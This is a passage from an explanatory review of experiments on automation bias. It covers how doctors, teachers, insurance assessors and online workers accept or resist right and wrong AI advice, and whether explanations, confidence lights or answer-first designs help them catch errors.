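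In those 98, doctors who saw the wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 57% of the time, compared with 40% for doctors who didn't see it. The difference of about 17 points could still be due to chance (p = 0.09). Counting every shared mistake as overreliance would have put the effect of the advice at 57 points, more than three times as large.

The published totals can also be used to compare how often the doctor's first diagnosis was correct, assuming that whenever the doctor and the AI were both right, the doctor was counted as agreeing with the AI.

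| First diagnosis correct | AI hidden | AI visible |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI's main suggestion was right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| When the AI's main suggestion was wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |

By this rough estimate, the assistant added about 18 points when it was right and removed about 18 when it was wrong. The doctors did better overall with it because it was right more often than wrong. The study's main measure was whether any of a doctor's three diagnoses was correct, and by that measure the AI raised adjusted accuracy from 62.3% to 74.6%. Consultations averaged 364 seconds with the assistant and 329 without it, so it didn't save time.

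Cusacovich and colleagues also reported that the AI raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points on the easiest quarter. They graded difficulty by how often the unassisted doctors in the same study got each case right. A case that those doctors got wrong by chance would therefore count as hard, and the AI would then appear to help with it. At least one author is also affiliated with a company that makes the assistant. An independent repeat with difficulty graded in advance would be a more convincing guide to when doctors should ignore the AI.

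### The same wrong mark from a colleague

Automation bias is supposed to be a tendency to trust machines in particular too much. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by giving 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece identical wrong advice and changing only its stated source.

Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For others, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points out.

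| Average distance from the fair mark (points) | Colleague's mark | AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient | 1.94 | 1.82 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the correction made by teachers who thought the mark came from a colleague. For the lenient mark, the label made no reliable difference. The experiment suggests that teachers are more easily persuaded by an AI's harsh marks than by its lenient ones, and doesn't support a general tendency to defer to machines.

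The label also accounts for only a small part of the error. Teachers who believed a colleague had given the harsh mark were still 1.39 points out on average, even with the list of right and wrong answers in front of them. Most of the error came from having a wrong mark already on the page, so replacing the AI with a human first marker would not eliminate it.

Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who considered themselves good with technology seemed to defer most to the harsh AI mark, although the differences between groups were uncertain. This again gives little reason to expect familiarity with AI to protect people from wrong advice. The paper's explanation for the main result, that much of the effect comes from teachers' belief in the AI's ability, is less convincing. Teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both scenarios, and they gave those ratings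 after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice.

### When the AI is the better judge

All of these experiments treat resisting wrong advice as the goal. But if the AI is more accurate than the person using it, rejecting its right answers can do more harm than accepting its wrong ones, as it did with Dell'Acqua's recruiters.

The trial by Goh and colleagues made this argument prominent. They gave 25 doctors access to GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and another 25 only the usual resources. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The GPT-4 group also took less time per case, 519 seconds instead of 565, but that could also be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some of that gap may reflect better prompting, because the researchers had refined their prompt and many of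 the doctors had rarely used such a tool.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two newer trials in which AI helped doctors, but doctors using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In the first, a 2025 trial of decisions about patient care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it and took longer. The second, from 2026, tested AI as a first and as a second opinion, and doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources.

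The formula for the reviewer's accuracy shows what it takes to gain one. The AI alone scores p, the share of its advice that is right. A reviewer who accepts a share a of the right advice and corrects a share r of the wrong advice improves on that only if

(1 − p) × r > p × (1 − a)

The left side is the share of all cases in which the reviewer corrects an AI error, and the right side is the share in which the reviewer spoils a right answer. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of its right answers. The reviewer must then correct more than 45% of the AI's errors to improve accuracy. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer will lower accuracy even if they correct every error.

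In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 exam-style questions, first alone and then with the answer and sources of an AI system called CORA. The researchers did not plant errors in CORA's advice. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In the 48 cases where a doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 31 times (64.6%).

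The published counts imply that CORA was right on 644 of the 736 occasions, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have scored about five points higher by copying it every time. The result is still a success by the usual standards.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Doctor's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

The doctors avoided 31 of CORA's errors but gave wrong answers to 67 questions that it had got right. Had they done both at the same rates with another AI, they would have improved on it only if it was right less than about 76% of the time. CORA used Llama 4, a model well behind the best of 2026, and the doctors would have to be more accurate to improve on a stronger one.

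Tests outside the laboratory have had similar results for some tasks. epocrates reports a study of 46,912 emergency visits in which nurses and a model each predicted whether the patient would be admitted to hospital. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%, and adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone. Sánchez describes a trial of an autonomous system that screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reviewing the images. The system identified 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, which met the targets agreed in advance with the US regulator.

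It is therefore reasonable to leave a superior AI unchecked where somebody has established that it is superior, but establishing this is harder than it looks. With a written case, the AI starts with facts that a doctor would normally have to uncover by asking questions and examining the patient. In the Madrid consultations, the assistant had only the information revealed in the conversation, and its performance alone did not differ significantly from that of the doctors using it. An AI can also be better on average but worse on particular patients, like the one in the nursing study.

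An AI that performs well in one setting can also perform poorly in another. The radiographers' AI did well in laboratory tests but little better than chance on hospital images. Sánchez cites a sepsis warning system already in use in hospitals that scored 0.63 in an external validation, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The developer's figures would not have shown this, so an employer who stops reviewing individual decisions should still audit a sample.

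The same reasoning suggests that the reviewers who remain should override a good AI only when they have a specific reason. Being generally suspicious of it lowers accuracy, but overriding it for a specific reason may not. A doctor may know something the AI has not been told, such as a symptom the patient mentioned in the corridor, and the averages in these trials don't reflect that kind of reason to disagree.

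### What planted errors can show

Researchers plant errors because real ones may be too rare to study. If the AI in the Pakistani trial had been wrong 1% of the time, the 44 doctors would have seen two or three wrong recommendations in total. Even when experiments used an AI's own mistakes, most involved a weak AI or hard cases.

| Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Source of the errors | Comparison |
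|---|---|---|---|
| AI-trained doctors in Pakistan | 50% | Planted | Doctors with error-free advice |
| Radiologists rating mammograms | 30%, after ten correct suggestions | Planted | Cases with correct suggestions |
| Breast-screening readers | 47% | Real mistakes, deliberately over-represented | The same readers unaided |
| Radiographers and students | 43% | The AI's own | Their first answers |
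| Family doctors in Madrid | 38% | The AI's own, on hard cases | Consultations without AI |
| Dermatology doctors | 12.5% | The AI's own | Their first answers |

Such experiments measure how much accuracy falls when the advice is wrong. To estimate the loss in average accuracy, an employer has to multiply that fall by how often the AI is wrong in the employer's own work. A loss of 28 points per flawed case lowers overall accuracy by 14 points when half the recommendations are flawed, but by 0.28 points when one in a hundred is. A modest benefit on the other 99 cases would easily outweigh the smaller loss.

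*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists reviewed cases with and without AI. In 0.6% of observations, their accuracy fell after they saw the AI's advice, and in 0.2% they had adopted an erroneous AI answer. These are shares of all observations, so they don't measure how often pathologists resisted a wrong answer. Reassuring results like these can therefore be right even when more alarming results are right too.

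The multiplication gives only a first estimate, because people may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In the radiographers' experiment, average trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale after three examinations. A trial with many errors could therefore understate how often reviewers at work would accept a given error.

Other features of these trials could exaggerate the danger. Researchers can plant an error in a case that a doctor would have got right alone, so the wrong advice can reduce accuracy more. An AI's own errors fall partly on cases that doctors also find hard. In Madrid, 40% of unassisted doctors made the same mistake. A written case also ends with the doctor's answer, whereas in a hospital a test result, a colleague or the patient's return might reveal the error before it did harm.

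A trial in ordinary practice measures these effects together. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, cancers between screenings were no more common with AI support, which is good evidence that the AI's real error rate did not let more cancers through overall. The trial can't show how readers behaved on the cancers that the AI missed, because a reader who overlooked those could still have found more cancers overall by catching more of the others.

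## Whether explanations help people catch wrong advice

People who can't tell good advice from bad, like the nursing students, need better evidence to check it against, and a common proposal is to show them the AI's reasons. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. The highlight gives a doctor an immediate reason to doubt the diagnosis; without it, the doctor would have to trust the AI or read the whole scan.

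In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. But across all types of explanation combined, 50% of participants trusted false AI diagnoses.

Explanations can fail to help in two ways. If checking an explanation takes about as long as doing the task, a busy reviewer will skip the check. An explanation can also make an answer more convincing whether or not it is right, so people agree with the AI more often but are no better at telling when it is right.

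### Reviews and logic questions

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in the experiments they compared, the AI alone did better than people working with it. An explanation could therefore have raised accuracy just by persuading people to agree with the AI. To rule this out, the researchers chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

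The participants were 1,626 online workers. Some read 50 reviews, either of beers or of books, and judged whether each was mostly positive or negative. Others answered 20 questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the most influential words or, in one version, a phrase that a researcher had picked out. For LSAT questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences, adapted from the preparation book. Some versions explained only the AI's answer, while others also explained its second choice.

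On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was also more accurate than the AI alone. Adding highlights that supported the AI's answer gave 88%. In all three tasks, no explanation, even one written by a person, improved accuracy significantly over showing the answer and confidence alone. Participants did like the human explanations better. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw highlights picked by humans rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

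On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. But on the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly by themselves, and the researchers suggest that they learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make some obvious mistakes.

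One version of the explanations gave reasons for both answers only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases. But anyone who doubted its answer still had to work out the right one, and people's overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

Bansal and colleagues did not test whether explanations made people faster. Participants spent about 17 seconds on a review and about a minute on an LSAT question. Among those who mentioned using the highlights, around 30% said the highlights helped them read faster, and 17% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. But a reader who stopped at the highlighted opening of one book review would have seen its praise and missed the complaint at the end.

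### Paths through a maze

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. By this account, Bansal and colleagues found no improvement because judging a review takes little effort anyway, and the LSAT arguments were hard to follow.

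In five studies, 731 people looked for the way out of mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was connected to the start. An AI named the correct exit 80% of the time. Some people saw only its answer, while others also saw a path from the start to the exit it had chosen, either highlighted on the maze or written out as directions (such as "left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

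| Explanation | Maze size | Overreliance compared with the answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path | 10 × 10 | About the same |
| Highlighted path | 25 × 25 | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path | 50 × 50 | Lower |
| Written directions | All three sizes | About the same |
| Highlighted path that stops at a wall | 50 × 50 | Lower |
| Highlighted path that turns blue after crossing a wall | 50 × 50 | Lower, at 0% |

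In the largest mazes, the highlighted path also made people more accurate overall. The written directions contained the same information but didn't help, so a complete and correct explanation is not enough if people have to work to use it. In a study of 114 people, overreliance was also lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent, and the highlighted path helped even with these bonuses.

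The result for the blue path comes from only 15 people and would be hard to reproduce in a workplace. Software that detects where a path crosses a wall has already established that the explanation is invalid, so it could send the answer back to the AI without involving a person.

The maze studies also differ from Bansal and colleagues' experiment in ways that favour explanations. Every wrong answer in the maze studies came with a visible flaw, whereas the praise highlighted in a negative review is real. The comparison group in the maze studies saw no confidence score, so the studies can't show whether a path helps people more than a score would.

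Vasconcelos and colleagues focused on overreliance. They measured how much people valued a highlighted path through a maze, but did not report how many seconds it saved. In one comparison, 38 people could solve a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits, worth 10 cents, or accept fewer credits to see an explanation as well. They valued the highlighted path about 19 credits more than the written directions, so people apparently notice which explanations save them effort.

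### When an explanation can prove the answer

Fok and Weld, who also worked on Bansal and colleagues' study, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. An accurate description of the AI's reasoning matters much less for a single decision. Highlighted words, for example, may show exactly what influenced the AI without helping the reader tell whether it was right. If an AI picks the exit to a maze and shows a path to it, a person can confirm the exit by checking the path, without knowing how the AI found it.

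To support this, Fok and Weld classified 29 combinations of study and task. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, people with the AI did not do better than both. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation. This is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already available.

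The formula for the reviewer's accuracy shows why verification is so valuable. Suppose an explanation lets the reviewer recognise every right answer and every wrong one, and the reviewer works out the answer alone whenever the AI is wrong. If p is the share of advice that is right and u is the reviewer's unaided accuracy, then

accuracy = p + (1 − p) × u

This is never lower than u. In Fok and Weld's example, a person who is right 80% of the time gets help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time, and still improves to 82%. The AI's break-even accuracy falls to zero, so a poor AI wastes the reviewer's time but does no other harm.

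The time it takes follows from the same assumptions. If checking an explanation takes k minutes and doing the task alone takes t minutes, then

average time = k + (1 − p) × t

The AI saves time only if k, the time spent checking its advice, is less than p × t, where p is the probability that the advice is right and t is the time the task takes without the AI. Checking must therefore take less than 90% as long as the task if the AI is right 90% of the time, and less than 10% as long if it is right 10% of the time.

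Few explanations fully meet this standard. Even in a maze, a path that crosses a wall shows only that the path is wrong. Another route to the same exit may be valid, so the reviewer still has to solve the maze. If the question is which exit is nearest, a valid path to one exit isn't enough, because the reviewer would need to see the shortest path to each. Similarly, an explanation of why software flagged one nodule doesn't help a radiologist find another that the software missed.

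In some decisions, people can't check the AI's forecast before they act. A judge can't verify whether a defendant will reoffend, and a lender can't verify whether a borrower will default. An explanation may show that the AI left out something important, but it can't prove that the forecast is right.

### One wrong answer, explained twice

An invented insurance claim shows the difference between a persuasive explanation and a checkable one. A pipe bursts and floods the kitchen while a homeowner is away for 45 days. The AI recommends rejecting the claim because the house was empty for too long. This is wrong because the policy covers leaks in houses left empty for up to 60 days.

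The assessor might see this rationale: "The home was empty for 45 days before the leak. Leaks in empty homes go unnoticed and cause more damage, so insurers often exclude them after 30 days." All of this could be true, and a careful reader would find no fault in the logic. To catch the mistake, the assessor has to find the relevant clause in the policy, which is most of the work of deciding the claim.

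Suppose the AI gives the same answer with two links instead. One opens the policy at the clause with the 60-day limit. The other opens the claim form, where the homeowner wrote that the house was empty from 2 January and that the pipe burst on 16 February. The assessor sees that the house had been empty for 45 days, which is within the limit, and rejects the advice.

In the earlier insurance example, the AI gets 90 out of 100 claims right. An assessor working alone takes ten minutes per claim and gets 85 right, including eight of the ten that the AI gets wrong. Suppose reading a rationale takes half a minute, and checking the links takes one minute and exposes every mistake.

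| What the assessor does | Minutes per claim | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 10 | 85 |
| Reads the rationale and accepts the advice | 0.5 | 90 |
| Checks the links, and works alone if the advice is wrong | 2 | 98 |

Checking the links takes a minute and a half longer per claim than accepting the rationale and prevents eight mistakes per 100 claims, so it is worth the time if a mistake wastes more than about 19 minutes. If the links exposed only half of the AI's mistakes, the assessor would take 1.5 minutes per claim and get 94 of 100 right, and checking would be worth the time if a mistake wasted more than 25 minutes.

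Links can mislead too, because a source makes it easier to catch a false statement than an omission. If an amendment on another page had cut the limit to 30 days, an AI that missed it would recommend paying the claim and link to the original clause, and the assessor would confirm a wrong answer. Omissions were also the harder error to prevent in Skitka's flight simulator. The links must open the policy itself, because an AI that misreads a clause can also misquote it.

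### Explanations written to persuade

Language models can produce a fluent rationale for almost any answer, and people respond well to these rationales. Truss and Schmitt (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts explaining an AI's output, with and without a written explanation from a language model. On five-point scales, the written explanation raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26. These ratings don't measure whether people became better at noticing when the AI was wrong.

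Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, gave 320 people short profiles of real individuals and asked them to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Three-quarters of the participants also saw an explanation from the same model in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

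None of the explanation styles changed accuracy significantly. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone (p = 0.03), and the persuasive style showed a similar tendency. Reliance rose about as much on wrong predictions as on right ones, and sometimes more. Extreme persuasion increased reliance less than the other styles, perhaps because people found it overdone. An employer can't keep people from following wrong predictions more often just by asking for a neutral tone, since the neutral style had the clearest effect on reliance.

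The explanations did not save time either. People took longest to answer after reading the extremely persuasive ones, although response times varied widely. The measured times also understate the delay, because timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared on the screen, word by word. At the speed the researchers used, 100 words would take about six seconds to appear.

People can do little to verify the AI's advice in these tasks. A student's profile lists absences, study time and past failures, but no combination of them proves that the student passed. The explanation can only interpret facts they have already seen.

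### Skin images, from the public to doctors

The largest of the recent medical experiments, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested both lay people and doctors. The 623 lay participants judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right on ten of them. It gave its answer and confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation.

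The written explanations came from a different model, GPT-4V. The researchers gave it the first AI's diagnosis and asked it to explain that diagnosis, whether or not it was correct. For one harmless mole that the first AI had labelled melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, and the mole was irregular, so someone without training had little reason to object.

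The table shows how the AI's help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points, and how often the AI would have to be right for its help to leave overall accuracy unchanged.

| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

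The written explanation made both the gain and the loss about one and a half times as large as with confidence only. The break-even accuracy hardly changed, because people followed the AI more without becoming much better at choosing when to follow it. In Xu and colleagues' results, people who saw similar images lost more accuracy from wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. The researchers still recommend similar images as a safer choice for the public, arguing that they encourage active comparison.

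There is a case for persuading people to follow the AI here, because it was more accurate than they were unaided (69.7%), so following it more often raised their average accuracy. Compared with showing only the AI's confidence, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. It therefore improves average accuracy if the AI is right more than 58% of the time. If a mistake caused by wrong advice does three times as much damage as other mistakes, the break-even accuracy rises to 80%, just below the AI's accuracy in the experiment. The overall differences between the types of explanation were not statistically significant.

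Some of the burden of wrong advice may fall on other people. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department at Columbia (DBMI), describes patients who arrive convinced of an AI's wrong diagnosis. The doctor then has to make the right diagnosis and talk the patient out of the wrong one.

In a second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and the AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 17.7 when they also saw a written explanation, but that difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy.

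This result was presented as evidence that doctors resist bad advice, both in *Nature Medicine*, which published the two experiments in August 2026, and in the coverage that followed. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians "caught AI errors". The accuracy figures can't establish that. About nine in ten of the doctors' unaided diagnoses were wrong, and replacing a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis doesn't lower accuracy. Accuracy could therefore barely have fallen even if the doctors had accepted every wrong diagnosis the AI gave them.

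Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. A larger share of them than of the doctors deferred to the AI, meaning they were right only on cases where the AI was right. But this measure also counts people who ignored the AI and reached a different wrong answer, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in diagnostic skill. Even among doctors given written explanations, the share who deferred was 19 percentage points higher for those who saw the AI's answer before giving their own.

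### Radiologists and dermatologists

Specialists should be best able to use an explanation because they can compare each stated reason with the image, and the evidence for them is somewhat more favourable. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment with 76 dermatologists, who scored 79.9% with an AI's answer alone and 82.7% when it also gave explanations like a dermatologist's. The score averages the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless cases they cleared. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The score combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so the dermatologists may have become better at spotting errors or more willing to follow a good AI.

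*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared formats of explanation for radiologists. According to HealthManagement.org's summary, *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists made the most accurate diagnoses when the AI explained its reasoning step by step, which also helped them judge when to rely on it. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the AI listed possible diagnoses, even though doctors routinely use such lists.

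LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, says that step-by-step reasoning can reveal the AI's assumptions, while short answers and bare lists can create misplaced confidence. This fits Fok and Weld's argument. If the AI's reasoning shows that it based a diagnosis on a smooth edge, a radiologist can check that edge. A list of alternatives gives the radiologist less to check and may suggest that the AI has ruled them out.

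This is harder to reconcile with the results for primary care doctors, who gained least from written explanations. One possible reason is that they knew too little about skin diseases to check the explanations against the photograph. Another is that GPT-4V had to justify an answer it hadn't generated, so its text was closer to advocacy than to a chain of reasoning. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show which reason is correct.

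### When the reading time pays off

Even a good explanation of 100 words takes 25 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. That is longer than people spent judging an entire review in Bansal and colleagues' study. A Singapore radiologist who took 12 seconds to finalise a normal X-ray would need about three times as long if each report came with 100 words to read. On quick tasks like these, an explanation has to be clear at a glance or appear only in doubtful cases.

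The evidence is strongest for explanations that let people confirm or refute an answer much faster than they could work it out. Examples include a highlighted route through a large maze and a passage from a trusted document that answers a factual question. These explanations can help people without special training, provided the mistake is visible in what they are shown. A one-minute check is much quicker than reading a long insurance policy, but reading a short review in full may be just as quick as checking an explanation.

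Step-by-step reasoning about features they can see is promising for specialists, but the published gains are modest and nobody has shown that they outweigh the extra reading time in a busy clinic. Primary care doctors did at least as well with only the AI's answer and confidence, and had less to read. For the public, a fluent medical explanation mainly increases agreement with the AI. A developer who wants people to catch the AI's mistakes would need to offer something else, such as evidence they can check or, as in Spatola's instruction-only format, help with doing the task themselves.

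## Reliability signals, first judgements and other prompts to check

Explanations give reviewers something to check. Other designs are meant to change when or how carefully people check. A warning can mark the advice most likely to be wrong. Software can also ask for the reviewer's own answer first, hand over only part of a task, or show advice only where it is likely to help. The aim is to help people catch more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice or losing all the time the AI saves.

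### A traffic light beside the advice

A reliability signal shows the reviewer how likely the advice is to be right. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial that tested two signals together. In the trial, 72 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 on each. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. A control group saw only the recommendations. The other doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a score and a coloured light for each recommendation.

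Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings to set the light's colour. Under the rules in the trial's registration, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, green if it was 100%, and orange if it was in between.

Doctors with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher across the six cases (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the signals made no difference on the other three cases, the gain averaged about 15 points on the three flawed ones. The trial can't show which signal raised scores, since the same doctors saw both. A plain reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes might have been enough to produce the gain.

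A doctor can read the light in a second, but a red light is useful only if there is then time to investigate. The registration allowed about 75 minutes for the six cases, or more than 12 minutes each. A doctor with less time might see the same red light and be unable to act on it.

The planted errors may also have made the light look better than it would be in real use. GPT-5.1 was rating text that people had altered, so it could notice a mistake it would not have made. When ChatGPT-5.1 makes the mistake itself, the same model provides a third of the rating, and the other two models may miss the same mistake.

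### When the signal is wrong

A light can fail to mark wrong advice, and it can mark right advice by mistake. In the insurance example, the AI is right on 90 claims in 100. Suppose a light wrongly marks nine of those 90, along with some of the ten that the AI gets wrong. The assessor spends ten minutes working out each marked claim alone, and half a minute accepting the advice on each of the others. The table compares this assessor with the quick and careful reviewers, who have no light.

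| | Minutes per claim | Correct on the 90 claims with right advice | Correct on the 10 with wrong advice | Correct in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick reviewer, no light | 4 | 88 | 3 | 91 |
| Careful reviewer, no light | 7 | 83 | 8 | 91 |
| Light marks 8 of the 10 | 2.1 | 88.7 | 6.4 | 95.1 |
| Light marks 5 of the 10 | 1.8 | 88.7 | 4.0 | 92.7 |
| Light marks 2 of the 10 | 1.5 | 88.7 | 1.6 | 90.3 |

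Even a light that misses half of the AI's mistakes makes the assessor faster and more accurate on average than either reviewer without one. But the careful reviewer, who catches eight of the ten wrong recommendations without a light, would catch only four by following this one. The same light would help the quick reviewer, who catches three without it and gains from any light that marks at least four of the ten.

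Some signals are too weak to be worth following. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, asked GPT-5-mini nearly 1,900 questions and had it state its confidence in each answer. Its confidence was distributed in much the same way for right and wrong answers. On questions about spotting deception, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

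### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's first impression. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online workers. For each photographed meal, the workers had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

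There were three forcing designs. In one, people answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. Two simpler designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The last row is calculated from the other two rows.

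| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people still did much worse than those without AI. Forcing also seems to have made people slightly less likely to benefit from right advice, so average accuracy hardly changed. On these figures, forcing gives higher average accuracy than an immediate explanation only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. With a more accurate AI, the case for forcing has to be that it limits the damage from wrong advice.

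The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people answer first over making them wait or press a button. Showing the AI's confidence didn't improve on an explanation alone. The designs can add a lot of time. A 30-second wait adds six and a half minutes to a block of 13 meals, in a study that took people 15 minutes on average. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles, people under time pressure took 14 seconds longer per puzzle when they had to answer first.

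Users may also resist the designs that protect them. Buçinca and colleagues found that people considered the forcing designs more complex, and that those who liked and trusted their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Forcing also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped others. When the AI's advice was wrong, the share of this group who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

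Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people predicted violence by psychiatric patients. The three forcing designs it tested failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, most clearly among people who don't enjoy demanding mental work.

The kind of question matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, others answered what-if questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group did both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't add to mental effort. Asking both kinds was no better, and may have been worse. But people thought the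 what-if questions were more helpful, so an employer who chose by asking staff would probably pick the less effective kind.

Giving a first answer can help people resist wrong advice because they have something to defend, but it can also make them resist right advice. In an analysis of 206 answers from 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's. This held after the researchers adjusted for whether each answer was right. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the analysis only after running the study.

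### Doctors and a failing AI

Forcing can also fail with trained professionals. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, summarises a November 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

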